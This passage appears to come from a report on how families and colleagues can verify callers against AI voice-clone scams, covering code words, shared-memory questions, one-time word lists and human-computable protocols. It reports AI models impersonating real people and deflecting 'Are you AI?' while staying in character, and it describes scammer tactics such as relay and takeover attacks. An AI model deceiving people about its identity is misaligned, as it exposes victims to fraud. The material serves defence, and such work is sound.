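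A password manager stores an encrypted copy, which is much safer than an unencrypted one. An intruder who steals it can still test master passwords offline, so every password inside is only as safe as the master password. A memorized six-word phrase works well as the master password, and EFF recommends using one this way. The software decrypts the passwords only when it starts, so Bonneau and Schechter think users may accept several seconds of hashing, which also slows an intruder's guesses. Encryption does not protect against spyware that captures the master phrase as the user types it.

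A secret written on paper stays out of the digital record unless someone photographs or scans it. But if a phrase exists only on paper, anyone holding the paper can pass the check, and the owner can't pass without it. That makes the phrase more like a printed list of one-time codes, which NIST counts as "something you have", than a password, which NIST counts as "something you know" even if its owner has recorded it.

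The safer kind of storage depends on whom the owner fears. A relative or a burglar can read a note in a drawer, while a distant AI can't. Splitting a six-word phrase between two places helps somewhat, since a thief who finds one half still has to guess three words. That would take billions of attempts, which is impractical at a login page but would take only half a second offline against a fast hash.

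## Secrets agreed in person and never written down

An agreed secret is a word, phrase or rule that people choose in person and keep only in memory. Family code words are the best-known kind. A family might also agree on a rule, such as mentioning a fruit when calling in real trouble. Unlike a phrase in a password manager, an agreed secret has no stored copy for an intruder to steal. However, everyone who shares it has to remember it and keep it out of their messages and recordings.

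A secret word needs to be both hard to guess and unrecorded. Suppose Anna's family agree on "Biscuit", the name of her first dog, during a walk without their phones. No device heard them, but an adversary with the family's photographs will try that name early. Another family picks "panoramic" by rolling dice, then posts it in the family chat so that nobody forgets it. No model could have predicted that word, but an intruder can read it in the chat.

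The table shows the adversary's chance of success with three spoken guesses at one word.

| How the family got the word | The record doesn't contain it | The record contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Dice and a list of 7,776 words | 0.04% | nearly 100% |
| Their own choice | 10%, for example | nearly 100% |

### Three guesses at one word

The 0.04% is 3 divided by 7,776. The 10% is an assumption about how well a model could guess from the family's record. It might give the dog's name a 5% chance, the lake where they spend every August 3%, and the grandmother's home village 2%. The actual rate would vary with how cleverly each family chose its word. A scammer who called 10,000 families would get the right word from about 1,000 of them at the 10% rate, and from about four if they had all used dice.

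The two properties combine in a simple formula. Let $q$ be the chance that the record contains the word in a form the adversary can find, and let $g$ be the chance of guessing the word if it doesn't. The adversary then succeeds with probability

$$q + (1-q)\,g.$$

If $q$ is 5%, the adversary succeeds 14.5% of the time against the chosen word and 5.04% of the time against the random one. Adding a second random word would cut $g$ to about 1 in 20 million, but the adversary's overall success rate would only fall to 5%. For a check over the phone, a family that has drawn one word with dice should therefore focus on keeping that word out of the record.

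### The usual advice and a recent case

The FBI's December 2024 alert, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, advises families to create a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. Banks, charities and security companies now give similar but more detailed advice. *Safe Phrases*, from the British bank Starling, suggests something "simple yet random" that differs from the family's passwords, and recommends sharing it in person and changing it now and again. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) recommends agreeing on the word aloud and keeping it out of messages, emails and posts, in case someone hacks the accounts. WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word*, from the security company ESET, rules out pets and sports teams because a stranger could find them on social media.

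Some of the advice works less well against an AI with the full record. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* allows people to share the word through an encrypted channel and store it in a password manager. Both create a digital copy, and encryption in transit doesn't protect a message that stays readable on two phones. The Alliance also accepts inside jokes if outsiders couldn't understand them, but an AI can often find those in people's messages. Starling doesn't explain how to choose a random phrase, so many people will presumably think one up themselves.

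A case from May 2026 shows the kind of scam that a secret word agreed in person has to stop. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro in California. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She finally called her daughter, who had been at work all along.

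Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people, told Arshad that loved ones should agree on a code word. A code word might have helped Del Mastro, but it would have been harder to use than with a caller who claims to be Anna and stays on the line. The supposed daughter spoke only briefly, and the man did the rest of the talking. WeLiveSecurity says scammers do this deliberately, using the clone for a few seconds at a time and mixing it with sobbing. Del Mastro would have had to ask the man to get the word from her daughter. He would presumably have refused or threatened her, and she would then have had to treat his refusal as a sign of a hoax while believing that her daughter's life depended on obeying him.

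### Who has a code word and who would ask for it

Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) reports that about 18% of adults have created a family code word, while 81% worry about someone stealing their family's likeness. The security company surveyed 1,500 people online in the US, UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The 18% figure doesn't show how many of the code words are random, how many are saved in a group chat, or how many the whole family could still recall.

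Smaller studies have found people adopting the practice on their own initiative. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, 2025) held focus groups with 37 residents of a retirement facility in the northeastern US, aged 70 to 94. Many had already agreed on code words with their families. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, one participant's family set up code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices.

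No published study seems to have measured whether families remember their code word a year later, ask for it when a relative calls in distress, or refuse a caller who doesn't know it. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* came close by staging calls, but its participants suggested code words afterward and nobody tested them.

The indirect evidence suggests that asking for the secret is the hard part. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people use a code word only if they recognise that a call is suspicious, which gets harder as the clones improve. One participant caught an impostor who called her "grandma" but wouldn't give his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A better-prepared scammer would have had an answer, since grandsons' names are easy to look up.

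Even people who suspect fraud may still pay. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 8% of respondents said they would send whatever money a friend or relative seemed to need urgently, even if the call felt strange. People are not very good at predicting how they would behave in an emergency, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Arshad also describes the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected phishing but paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fakes who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

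If a family requires the agreed word for every request for money, however ordinary the call sounds, nobody has to judge whether the voice is real, and a genuine relative has no reason to feel insulted. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends practising, perhaps as a regular game, which should help people remember the word and make them more willing to ask for it.

### When the caller doesn't know the word

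A genuine caller may have forgotten the agreed word, so failing to give it is much weaker evidence than giving it. Suppose Anna's mother gets a frightened call in Anna's voice and thinks the caller is equally likely to be Anna or an impostor. She also thinks the real Anna has an 80% chance of remembering the word.

- If the word is random and the caller gives it, the odds are about 2,000 to 1 that the caller is Anna, since Anna succeeds 80% of the time and an impostor 0.04%.
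- If the family chose the word and an impostor has a 10% chance, a right answer makes the odds only 8 to 1.
- If the caller can't give a random word, the odds are about 5 to 1 that it is an impostor. One in six such callers would really be Anna.

Drawing the word at random makes a right answer stronger evidence that the caller is Anna, but a wrong answer becomes stronger evidence of an impostor only if Anna is more likely to remember the word. If practice raised her chance of remembering it to 98%, the odds against a caller who failed would rise from 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1.

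How well people remember a single family word is unknown. The experiments on random secrets in the previous section used five or more words, or long strings of letters, and recall depended heavily on practice. One word should be much easier to remember, but a family might go five years without using it and then need it from someone who has just had a car accident.

If Anna forgets the word 20% of the time, her mother would hang up on one real emergency call in five, so her mother needs another way to check. WeLiveSecurity recommends ending the call and then either calling the number saved in the address book or messaging an existing family group. Calling back works because a scammer who fakes Anna's caller ID still doesn't receive calls made to her number. The check can still fail when the real person is on a plane or asleep, and WeLiveSecurity notes that scammers may watch social media for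 such moments.

Helping the caller remember the secret word is dangerous. *Question EVERYTHING*, from the Police and Crime Commissioner for Surrey, England, warns people never to prompt a caller by giving away personal information. A hint such as "it's a kind of bird" might leave 30 candidates from a list of 7,776 words. An impostor with three guesses would then succeed 10% of the time, as often as with the badly chosen word.

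### What devices keep of a conversation

People usually agree on a secret word aloud, so it can end up in a recording even if nobody types it. Most devices that might record it are in the room for some other reason.

Smart speakers listen constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa" and normally send audio to the company's servers only after detecting it. Sometimes they mistake other speech for the wake word. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues measured how often this happens in *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) by playing 134 hours of television shows near popular models. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour, and on some devices a tenth of these lasted at least ten seconds.

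If a smart speaker mistakenly recorded ten seconds of every hour, a secret word spoken once would have about a 0.3% chance of being recorded. Repeating the word at ten scattered moments so that everyone learns it would raise the chance to nearly 3%. These are rough upper estimates for smart speakers in 2020, because most false activations were shorter than ten seconds.

Companies have kept such recordings, and outsiders have heard some of them. In 2019 a contractor leaked more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which found that devices had made 153 of them without a clear command. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty after the US government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete transcripts when parents asked.

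An accidental recording is useful to the adversary only if it shows which word matters. Ten seconds of speech contain about 25 words. If the recording shows that the family is choosing a code word but not which of the 25 they picked, an adversary with three guesses will succeed about 12% of the time. If someone says "so our code word is", the adversary needs only one guess, and an AI can find that sentence in years of recordings with a simple search.

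Devices that record all day are a much bigger problem. Bee, a wearable whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, listens to its owner's conversations and turns them into text. The company has said it doesn't keep the audio, but a transcript would still reveal the word. Transcription software can also keep running after a meeting seems to be over. In 2024 the engineer Alex Bilzerian reported that the service Otter had emailed him a transcript of a video meeting with investors that included hours of the investors' private conversation afterward. Even a phone video of a birthday cake can record the word if two people behind the camera are discussing it.

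All of these capture speech without anyone setting out to learn the secret. Deliberate surveillance is harder to avoid because the attacker can choose when to listen. Commercial spyware such as Pegasus can turn on a phone's microphone remotely, and a suspicious spouse can hide a recorder in the kitchen. Muting a smart speaker prevents its accidental recordings but doesn't stop spyware on a phone. Leaving phones, watches and other wearables in another room protects against both accidental recording and spyware on those devices, but not against a hidden recorder.

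The family can also choose the word without saying it. One person rolls the dice, and everyone silently reads the matching line of a printed list. A microphone would then pick up only the sound of the dice, but a camera would still record the page.

Location data reveals less than audio. Logs from two phones can show that Anna and her mother spent an afternoon by a lake, but not what they said to each other. If they picked their secret word by rolling dice, knowing where they were doesn't help the adversary guess it. But if they chose something they could see, the adversary might try "heron" or "jetty". Either way, the logs help the adversary work out who is likely to know the word.

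Even if no microphone picked up the word, it can enter the record later, for instance if someone texts a relative to ask what it was. The National Cybersecurity Alliance tells people to change the word if anyone posts a hint online, even by accident. If an adversary can read private messages, families should also change it after a hint in a private chat.

### Fifty people and one word

Everyone who knows a word might disclose it. If each of $n$ members has a probability $p$ of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them discloses it within $t$ years is

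$$1-(1-p)^{nt}.$$

If each person who knows a code word has a 1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, a word shared by 50 people has about a 39% chance of leaking within a year. A family of five that keeps the same word for ten years faces the same risk over that period, because both cases involve 50 person-years. The 1% is only an illustration. There seems to be no published measurement of how often people disclose a shared code word, and the rate probably differs a great deal between cautious and talkative people.

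Replacing the word regularly limits the damage from a leak, even one nobody has noticed. At the same 1% rate, a group can use a word for roughly five person-years before the chance of a leak reaches about 5%. A family of five would therefore replace it once a year, perhaps at a holiday when they all meet, while a group of 50 would have to meet every five weeks. Each time, people may forget the new word or confuse it with the old one, and a device could record the conversation in which they agree on it.

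Large groups give an impostor more guesses too. If it can call each of 50 members and try three words with each, it gets 150 guesses, which raises its chance of guessing a single random word from 0.04% to 1.9%. Adding a second random word would reduce that to about 1 in 400,000. Members could also warn each other after a failed call. But guessing is a small risk for a group whose word has a 39% chance of leaking.

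A shared word also can't distinguish one member from another. If everyone in Anna's extended family knows it, a cousin with a clone of Anna's voice can call her mother and pass the check. The word shows only that the caller belongs to the group or heard it from someone who does.

A separate secret for each pair solves this. Anna's mother would accept only the word that she and Anna share, which the cousin doesn't know. If one person discloses everything they know, the others can still recognise each other. The difficulty is the number of secrets:

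$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If each pair of people shares its own secret, a family of five needs ten secrets and each member has to remember four, which is plausible with some practice. A group of fifty needs 1,225, and each member has to remember 49. Hardly anyone would manage that without writing them down.

Splitting a large group into smaller ones is a compromise. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises against using one word for several groups. If 50 colleagues split into ten teams of five, each with its own word, the chance that some word leaks within a year is still about 39%. But each team's own risk is only about 5%, and one leaked word doesn't help an impostor deceive the other nine teams. People in different teams would need another way to check each other. They could use a coordinator who shares a separate secret with each team, although an attacker who deceived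 the coordinator could then reach everyone.

### When a member leaves

Someone who leaves a group still knows the word. After a divorce, the family has to assume the former spouse remembers it, however friendly the separation was. The remaining members need to meet and draw a new word. Until they do, the old one is unsafe for anything the former spouse might want to exploit.

A workplace that shares one secret word has to replace it whenever someone leaves. If a fifth of a 50-person department leaves each year, at separate times, the others have to agree on a new word ten times a year, and each new employee has to learn the current one in person. If each pair of colleagues has its own secret instead, nobody has to replace anything when a person leaves, because each colleague can stop accepting the secret they shared with that person. A family with an estranged member may find pair secrets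 easier to maintain for the same reason, even though there are more of them to learn at the start.

### Members whom an attacker deceives or coerces

An attacker can also ask for the word. They might call in Anna's voice, from what appears to be her phone, and apologize for having forgotten it. *Users really do answer telephone scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, who were not warned beforehand. A faked caller ID significantly increased the number of people who revealed their Social Security number. Those calls didn't have the advantage of a relative's cloned voice.

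If a relative forgets the word, the defence is to repeat it only in person, even if that means waiting until Christmas. The rule is easy to remember but awkward to apply to a real daughter, so the family has good reason to agree on it when they choose the word.

Some people keep trusting a scammer after their family has warned them. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people. Of the 3,979 posts that recorded the older person's reaction to a warning, 68% described resistance or continued involvement with the scammer. In one case, a grandfather dismissed a police warning because of how he thought his bank's alerts worked.

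The 68% figure isn't the share of older people who ignore warnings, because families are probably more likely to ask strangers for help when a warning has failed, and because Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the posts. Resistance was more common in romance and investment scams than in scams that impersonated authorities. A romance scammer usually invents a new identity, so a family code word wouldn't expose the lie. Someone who has trusted an online partner for months may also tell that partner the code word, and then defend the partner when relatives object. The family can replace the word but can't safely give the new one to that person, who may need it most.

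Coercion is different because the member knows something is wrong and can give a false word. The attacker has no stored copy to compare it with, so the only way to test it is to call another member, who may notice the failed attempt. This protection fails if the attacker can question two members separately and compare their answers, or has already heard the real word.

A family can add a duress word, which sounds like a correct answer to the attacker but tells the listener that someone is forcing the caller to speak. It is little use against a violent partner who lives in the house and knows both words. A person in that situation would be safer sharing a separate secret with a friend outside the household. Everyone also has to remember which word is which, because a caller who mixes them up after a real accident could send the family to the police instead of the hospital.

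## Questions about unrecorded shared memories

People who never agreed on a code word can still test a caller by asking about something they once did or said together. Old friends have many such memories to choose from. But nobody was trying to keep these events out of the record when they happened, so the person asking has to work out which ones left no trace, perhaps during an alarming call.

### The call to Ferrari

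In the best-known case, from July 2024, a Ferrari executive began receiving WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, based his account on anonymous sources and on messages that Bloomberg had seen. The messages to the executive mentioned a big acquisition, said to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and asked for discretion. They came from an unfamiliar number, and the profile picture of Vigna was not his usual one.

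Then the impostor phoned, using a clone of Vigna's voice that reproduced his southern Italian accent. He said he was calling from a different number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal might run into trouble connected with China and required a currency hedge. The executive was already suspicious and began to notice slight mechanical intonations. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said, and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, which was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni. The call ended abruptly. Ferrari lost nothing and opened an internal investigation.

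MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says only Vigna could have answered the executive's question about the book he had recommended. Whether that is true depends on how he recommended it, which neither this article nor Bloomberg's report mentions. Reggionline's *Cyber criminali tentano di truffare un dirigente Ferrari* (2024), a local Italian report, says Vigna spoke well of the book to the executive. They may have talked about it, but the phrase could also describe a message, and the report seems to rely on Bloomberg's.

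### What the caller would have needed

If Vigna recommended the book in a message, an adversary with either man's messages could have found the title in seconds. Even if he recommended it in person, the title might still have been in the record, for example if the executive ordered the book online or Vigna emailed the same recommendation to somebody else.

Without any such trace, the adversary would have had to guess. Vigna is a physicist who once worked at CERN, according to Bologna Business School's *BBS Leadership Lecture* (2023). A book about complexity fits that background, but so do many others. If a model could narrow the choice to 500 equally likely titles, three guesses would succeed 0.6% of the time.

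The real impostor probably had little more than public data. Recordings and photographs of Vigna are easy to find, and the caller didn't even fake Vigna's phone number. The case is good evidence that an improvised question can stop someone with a voice clone and public data, but very weak evidence that it would stop an adversary with the full record. The question also worked only because the executive was suspicious enough to ask it.

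### What makes a question strong

A strong question is about an event that left no trace, and nobody could predict its answer from the two people's tastes and habits. Both people must remember the answer, and nobody else can know it. Few memories meet all of these conditions.

Suppose Anna and her friend Ben had dinner at a restaurant last month and Ben paid by card. "Where did we eat?" is a bad question because the restaurant's name is in the bank's records, and may also be in a booking email and two location logs. "What did you eat?" is a little better, but the bill may list the dishes. Even if it doesn't, the menu is probably online, and if Ben is a vegetarian and only four of the main courses were vegetarian, three guesses would include the right one 75% of the time.

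Anna could ask what the couple at the next table were arguing about. No receipt shows that, and knowing Ben's tastes wouldn't help an AI guess it. But people often tell others about the events they remember best. If the argument was funny enough for Ben to remember, he may also have texted his sister about it on the way home, and that text would be in his digital record.

A remark made on a walk is less likely to have left a trace, provided no phone or wearable device was recording, but an AI may still be able to predict it. If Anna told Ben that she wanted to leave her job, and she had spent the previous month reading job advertisements, an AI with her browsing history would guess that early. If she said that a heron looked like her old headmaster, the AI would have almost no chance of guessing that. But Ben may not remember the remark exactly. He might answer "one of your teachers", and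 Anna would have to decide whether that counts.

A childhood nickname is easy to remember, but too many people may know it for it to prove who you are. If Anna's brother called her "Moth" when they were small, they will both remember it, and it may be older than any of their devices. But people use nicknames every day for years, so their parents, cousins and schoolmates probably know it too. Any of them could have written it in a message or under an old photograph. The nickname is a good test only if nobody else ever knew it and the two of them stopped using it before they started texting each other.

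### Questions that people wrote for their friends

Toomim, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Access Control by Testing for Shared Knowledge*, studied such questions as a way to control who could see photographs online. The owner of a photograph would set a question that the right people could answer, rather than list those people. One example was "What river did we float down for Keith's B-Day?"

The researchers asked 31 people to find photographs they wanted to show to some people but not others. The participants chose 179 and wrote 168 different questions. The median time to write one was eight seconds, which suggests that improvising a question is not hard. However, the participants were looking at a photograph rather than listening to a frightened relative.

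Online workers then tried to guess the answers. Ten workers attempted each question, with ten guesses each, and earned 75 cents for a right answer within three guesses or 25 cents for a later one. Some searched the web for clues. The workers succeeded 6% of the time within three guesses and 11% within ten. The participants had expected 14% of strangers to succeed within ten, a slight overestimate on average. Toomim and colleagues examined seven questions that were much easier than the people who wrote them had expected. Five had only a few possible answers, such as the days of the week, and a Google search answered the other two.

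These results apply only to strangers. The study didn't test acquaintances, who are often good at guessing security answers, or check whether the intended viewers could answer. Almost half of the questions were about the author's own life or tastes, such as their favourite spirit for mixed drinks, rather than something the author and viewer had done together. Many were meant to let in a group of friends, any of whom could have written the answer down, so an AI with the messages of one guest at Keith's birthday could probably name the river.

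Toomim and colleagues proposed showing the owner a log of all attempts, so that acquaintances would be discouraged from guessing by the risk of embarrassment. An impostor using someone else's voice doesn't face that risk.

### Memories that a phone can check

A computer can also ask about everyday memories if it can check the answers. For *Exploring Capturable Everyday Memory for Autobiographical Authentication*, Das, Hayashi and Hong (2013) built an Android app that logged its users' calls, texts, locations, searches and use of other apps. It asked them about the past 24 hours, for example who had called them at a certain time. Over two weeks, 24 people gave 2,167 answers.

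They got about 64% of the answers right, but their most common confidence rating was the maximum. They did better on questions about calls, texts and places than on those about apps and websites.

Participants also did worse when the right answer was unusual for them. Das and colleagues suggest that people often work out an answer from habit instead of remembering it. Someone who doesn't recall sending a text at 4:53 pm may reason that it must have gone to the friend they text most. Some of the correct answers in these results therefore reflect predictable behaviour, not memory, and an AI with the person's phone logs can work them out the same way.

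Because honest users make so many mistakes, the system doesn't require perfect answers. It checks whether the pattern of right and wrong answers, $r$, looks more like the user, $u$, or like an assumed adversary, $a$. Its confidence that the user is answering is

$$C = \frac{k\,P(r \mid u)}{P(r \mid u) + P(r \mid a)} \times S,$$

where $k$ is a constant close to 1 and $S$ is the share of questions on which the result, right or wrong, matched what the system expected from that user.

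Suppose a user gets each question right 64% of the time, and an adversary who has stolen the phone's logs always answers correctly. The user would get five out of five only 11% of the time, so a perfect score gives about 10% confidence that the person answering is the user. Four right answers and one mistake give about 80% confidence, because this adversary never makes mistakes.

An adversary who knows this can make mistakes on purpose. Das and colleagues simulated five kinds of impostor using data from their field study. Random guessers, and acquaintances who picked from the user's usual answers, scored about 15 out of 100 or less after five questions, while real users typically scored just over 70. An impostor who knew every answer often scored higher than the user unless the system was set up to expect such an impostor. The strongest impostor, who knew every answer but made mistakes as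 often as an average person, was sometimes indistinguishable from the user. When the system was set to guard against this impostor, real users scored only about 45.

An AI with the full record would have at least as much information as the strongest impostor, because the record includes the phone's log. A later proposal, *New Directions in Social Authentication*, has the same limitation. It would draw questions from users' private interactions on a social network, which keeps out strangers but not someone who has broken into the account. Because Ben was there, he can check a shared memory that no device recorded, which a computer can't do.

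### Nobody can check what left no trace

Ben still has to judge whether a memory left no trace, and he has only his own memory to go on. He may recall that his phone was in his coat, but not whether Anna's watch was recording. He can't know whether she described the evening in a diary, to a chatbot, or in a voice message to her mother. About half of the possible traces are on her side, and he can't trust what she tells him about them until he has verified her identity.

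As with a family code word, let $q$ be the chance that the record contains the answer and $g$ the chance of guessing the answer if it doesn't. A family can keep $q$ low for a code word by being careful, but for a shared memory $q$ depends on things that have already happened, and Ben can only estimate it.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to be Anna or an impostor, Anna would remember the answer 80% of the time, and $g$ is 2%. A right answer then makes the odds that the caller is Anna about 12 to 1 if $q$ is 5%, but only about 2 to 1 if $q$ is 40%. Ben can't tell from the answer which case he is in. A second right answer, about an unrelated occasion, would raise the odds to about 130 to 1 if $q$ is 5% for both memories, but only to about 4 to 1 if it is 40% for both.

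People may not estimate $q$ well. Participants in the photograph study predicted fairly accurately how often strangers would guess their answers, but they didn't have to consider an adversary who had their messages. Wang and Feamster's participants were poor judges of what a language model could infer. Some memories are easier to judge, such as a conversation while swimming or a holiday before either person owned a phone. Even then, one of the two people may have written about it years later.

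A mistake is also hard to discover. If Ben asks about something that is in Anna's messages, the impostor answers correctly and Ben feels reassured.

### Tests against AI impersonators

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can pass as a particular person in conversations with people who know them. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built models of 12 people from their own messages. After three-minute text chats, 114 people who knew them judged whether they had been talking to the person or an AI. The best model passed as the person in 44% of its chats, and the real people did in 71% of theirs. It was a small model that anyone can download, and training it cost less than five dollars.

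Giving this model a searchable memory of the person's life made it more convincing on personal topics such as holidays. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant definitely human, its average rating on these topics rose from 3.50 to 4.17, compared with 5.05 for the real people.

Participants consistently caught the AI when they asked about its current surroundings or about very recent events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show. These questions worked because the models had no live information. An AI agent that can search the web and read the person's location log could answer many of them, so they are a poor substitute for questions about a shared memory that was never recorded.

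A newer experiment, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), had people exchange texts with two others and decide which was a particular friend. They texted about an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. The researchers steered players away from questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because these would "trivialize the game". Without such questions, players identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, a result chance could explain. Those who chose wrongly still had a median confidence of 76%.

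The researchers then replaced the human impersonator with an AI that could search about 434,000 messages from ten years of one author's conversations. The author's acquaintances chose the real author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. This AI might have been able to answer the birthday question, since people often send a message to thank someone for a present. No published experiment seems to have let friends ask any questions they liked of an AI with someone's full record, and counted how often it could answer the ones they thought only the real person could.

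### Impostors who avoid the question

An impostor who doesn't know the answer can change the subject, for example by saying there is no time for games because the police are about to take the phone. The models that Shi and colleagues tested deflected the question "Are you AI?" while staying in character. The person asking can counter this by treating any refusal as a wrong answer, however good the excuse sounds.

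An impostor can more plausibly claim to have forgotten, because real friends forget events, as relatives forget code words. But Ben can ask about another event. If Anna would forget a given event 30% of the time and an impostor would know the answer 5% of the time, one failure turns even odds into about 3 to 1 that the caller is an impostor, and three failures on unrelated events make them about 32 to 1. However, if Anna has just had an accident, she might fail all three questions because of it, so Ben should still call her usual number.

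A skilled impostor can also get the answer from the person asking. If Ben asks what went wrong on their camping trip, the caller might laugh and say, "Don't remind me, I was so embarrassed." That reply fits nearly any mishap, and Ben may then reveal the answer himself by saying that anyone could have set fire to a tent. He should ask for a specific detail, wait for it, and not correct a wrong guess, because a correction such as "no, the other tent" gives the caller a hint.

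Ben could also ask about something that never happened, such as what the man on the ferry was selling. Anna would probably reply that they had never been on a ferry together. An AI with her full record might find no ferry trip there, but it couldn't rule out one that nobody recorded. If it invents an answer, Ben can tell it isn't Anna. If it says it doesn't remember, Ben learns very little, because the real Anna might politely say the same.

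## Using a secret without giving it away

If Anna says the family's code word on a call, a stranger beside her, a call-recording app or spyware on her mother's phone may pick it up, and an impostor can then repeat it. Likewise, NIST doesn't count passwords as resistant to replay, because the user gives the same answer every time.

Some victims have also given the code word to the wrong person by saying it before the caller did, according to the head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US organisation that helps victims. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), the news report that cites this account, therefore recommends that the caller always say the word first.

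### Replay, relay and takeover

In a replay attack, the adversary records a correct answer and repeats it later. Two people can prevent this by making sure no answer works twice.

In a relay attack, the adversary calls Anna's mother in Anna's voice while calling Anna in her mother's voice. When the mother asks a question, the adversary puts it to Anna and passes her answer back. This works even if no device ever recorded the memory in question, because the real Anna supplies the answer. Criminals have used a simpler version against bank customers for years. Krebs on Security (2021) described services that get one-time login codes out of people by phone, and advised readers to hang up on any unsolicited caller who asks for information. Putting the caller on hold while ringing the bank is not enough, because scammers can get around that.

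In a takeover, the adversary waits until the real people have finished the check. On a website, it might steal the data that keeps a user logged in, which NIST says can do damage similar to defeating the login. On a phone call, the real Anna could give the code word, and ten minutes later the adversary could use a synthetic voice to ask for money. Few scammers control a phone line well enough to do this, but a question at the start of the call can't stop one who does.

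### Lists of words that work once

The simplest defence against replay is a list of random words. Anna and her mother use each word once and then cross it out. NIST notes that even an attacker who records every keystroke can't reuse an answer from such a list.

The list runs out, though, and the two women then have to meet to make a new one. If they check each other once a week, they use 104 words a year. Few people would memorise that many, so the list will usually be on paper, and anyone who photographs it has all the remaining words. The women could realistically memorise three or four words for emergencies, provided they both remember which word comes next.

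An impostor can also obtain a one-time word before anyone has used it. Suppose an impostor calls Anna in her mother's voice and asks for word 12. If Anna gives it, the impostor can use that still-valid word on her mother, perhaps days later. To prevent this, Anna and her mother could keep separate columns of words, with the caller always giving a word from her own column first. The impostor would then have to give one of the mother's words before Anna gave one of hers. It could still relay words between them, but only while it had both women on the line.

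Organisations also have to protect their own copy of the list. NIST requires them to store it in hashed form and to use codes of at least six digits or the equivalent. NIST warned in earlier guidance that shorter codes, such as those on a printed grid card, are easy to recover from their hashes.

### Answers worked out in the head

Some banks ask callers for only part of a password, such as its second and fifth characters. Someone who listens to several of these calls can learn the other characters too, and NIST's guidance is to ask for the whole password. A better challenge would ask the caller to combine parts of the secret, so that the answer doesn't reveal them directly.

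*Secure Human Identification Protocols* (Hopper and Blum, 2001) proposed a way to prove you know a secret without stating it or using a device. The secret is a set of positions. Suppose it is 2, 5 and 9, and the verifier shows the digits 4710833962. The claimant adds the digits in those positions (7, 8 and 6) to get 21 and answers with the last digit, 1. The next challenge has different digits, so answering "1" again will probably be wrong.

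Each answer still leaks something. There are 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten, and one answer rules out about nine-tenths of them. After two answers, only one or two usually remain. A longer challenge helps, but with 200 digits, an eavesdropper can still find the secret by ordinary algebra after about 200 answers. Hopper and Blum have the claimant deliberately give a wrong answer now and then. The eavesdropper can't tell which answers are wrong, which makes the algebra extremely hard. But the mistakes have to be random, and that is difficult without dice.

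The two researchers tried the method on a drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon University that gave a free Coke to anyone who logged in. Each challenge had 200 positions, the secret picked out 15 of them, and users had to answer at least six of seven challenges correctly. In one week, 54 students and staff made 195 attempts, of which 155 (79%) succeeded. Successful logins took 166 seconds on average.

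With those settings and answers from 0 to 9, the secret has about 74 bits, and each answer reveals a little over two of them, even allowing for the deliberate mistakes. Five recorded logins would contain enough information to identify the secret, and after that the only protection is the amount of computation needed to find it. The best attack that Hopper and Blum knew would go through about 55 trillion combinations, which a well-equipped attacker could probably do today. Using 1,000 digits and 19 positions raises the number of combinations to about $2^{78}$, but the user must then find 19 places in a page of digits for every answer.

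An impostor who poses as the verifier needs much less computation. It can repeat each of several challenges until the right answers are obvious, then use algebra to find the secret. To prevent this, Hopper and Blum designed a second method, in which the user first checks that the challenge obeys another secret rule. A forged challenge would break the rule nine times out of ten. But reducing an impostor's chance of success to one in a million takes at least 576 additions, and Hopper and Blum considered both methods impractical.

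Easier methods have tended to be weaker. In 2006 Daphna Weinshall proposed a method in which users trace a path through a grid of pictures, turning according to whether they recognise each picture from a secret set. A year later, Philippe Golle and David Wagner showed that software that had observed a few logins could recover the set within seconds. Jeremiah Blocki, Manuel Blum and colleagues later suggested that users memorise a random digit for each of several dozen pictures and answer challenges with short sums. Answering is quick once the digits are learned, but learning them takes effort, and every observed answer still reveals a little about them. *Efficient Authentication from Hard Learning Problems*, by Kiltz, Pietrzak and colleagues, presents an efficient protocol that uses the same kind of hard problem as Hopper and Blum's and resists an attacker in the middle, but it is for computers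 rather than people.

### Comparing a weak secret without sending it

Two phones could compare the code word for their owners. If Anna's phone sent a hash of the word, though, anyone who recorded the hash could test every likely word offline. Hashing the word together with a fresh random number from her mother's phone would stop an attacker from reusing a recorded hash, but the attacker could still test guesses because the recording would include the random number.

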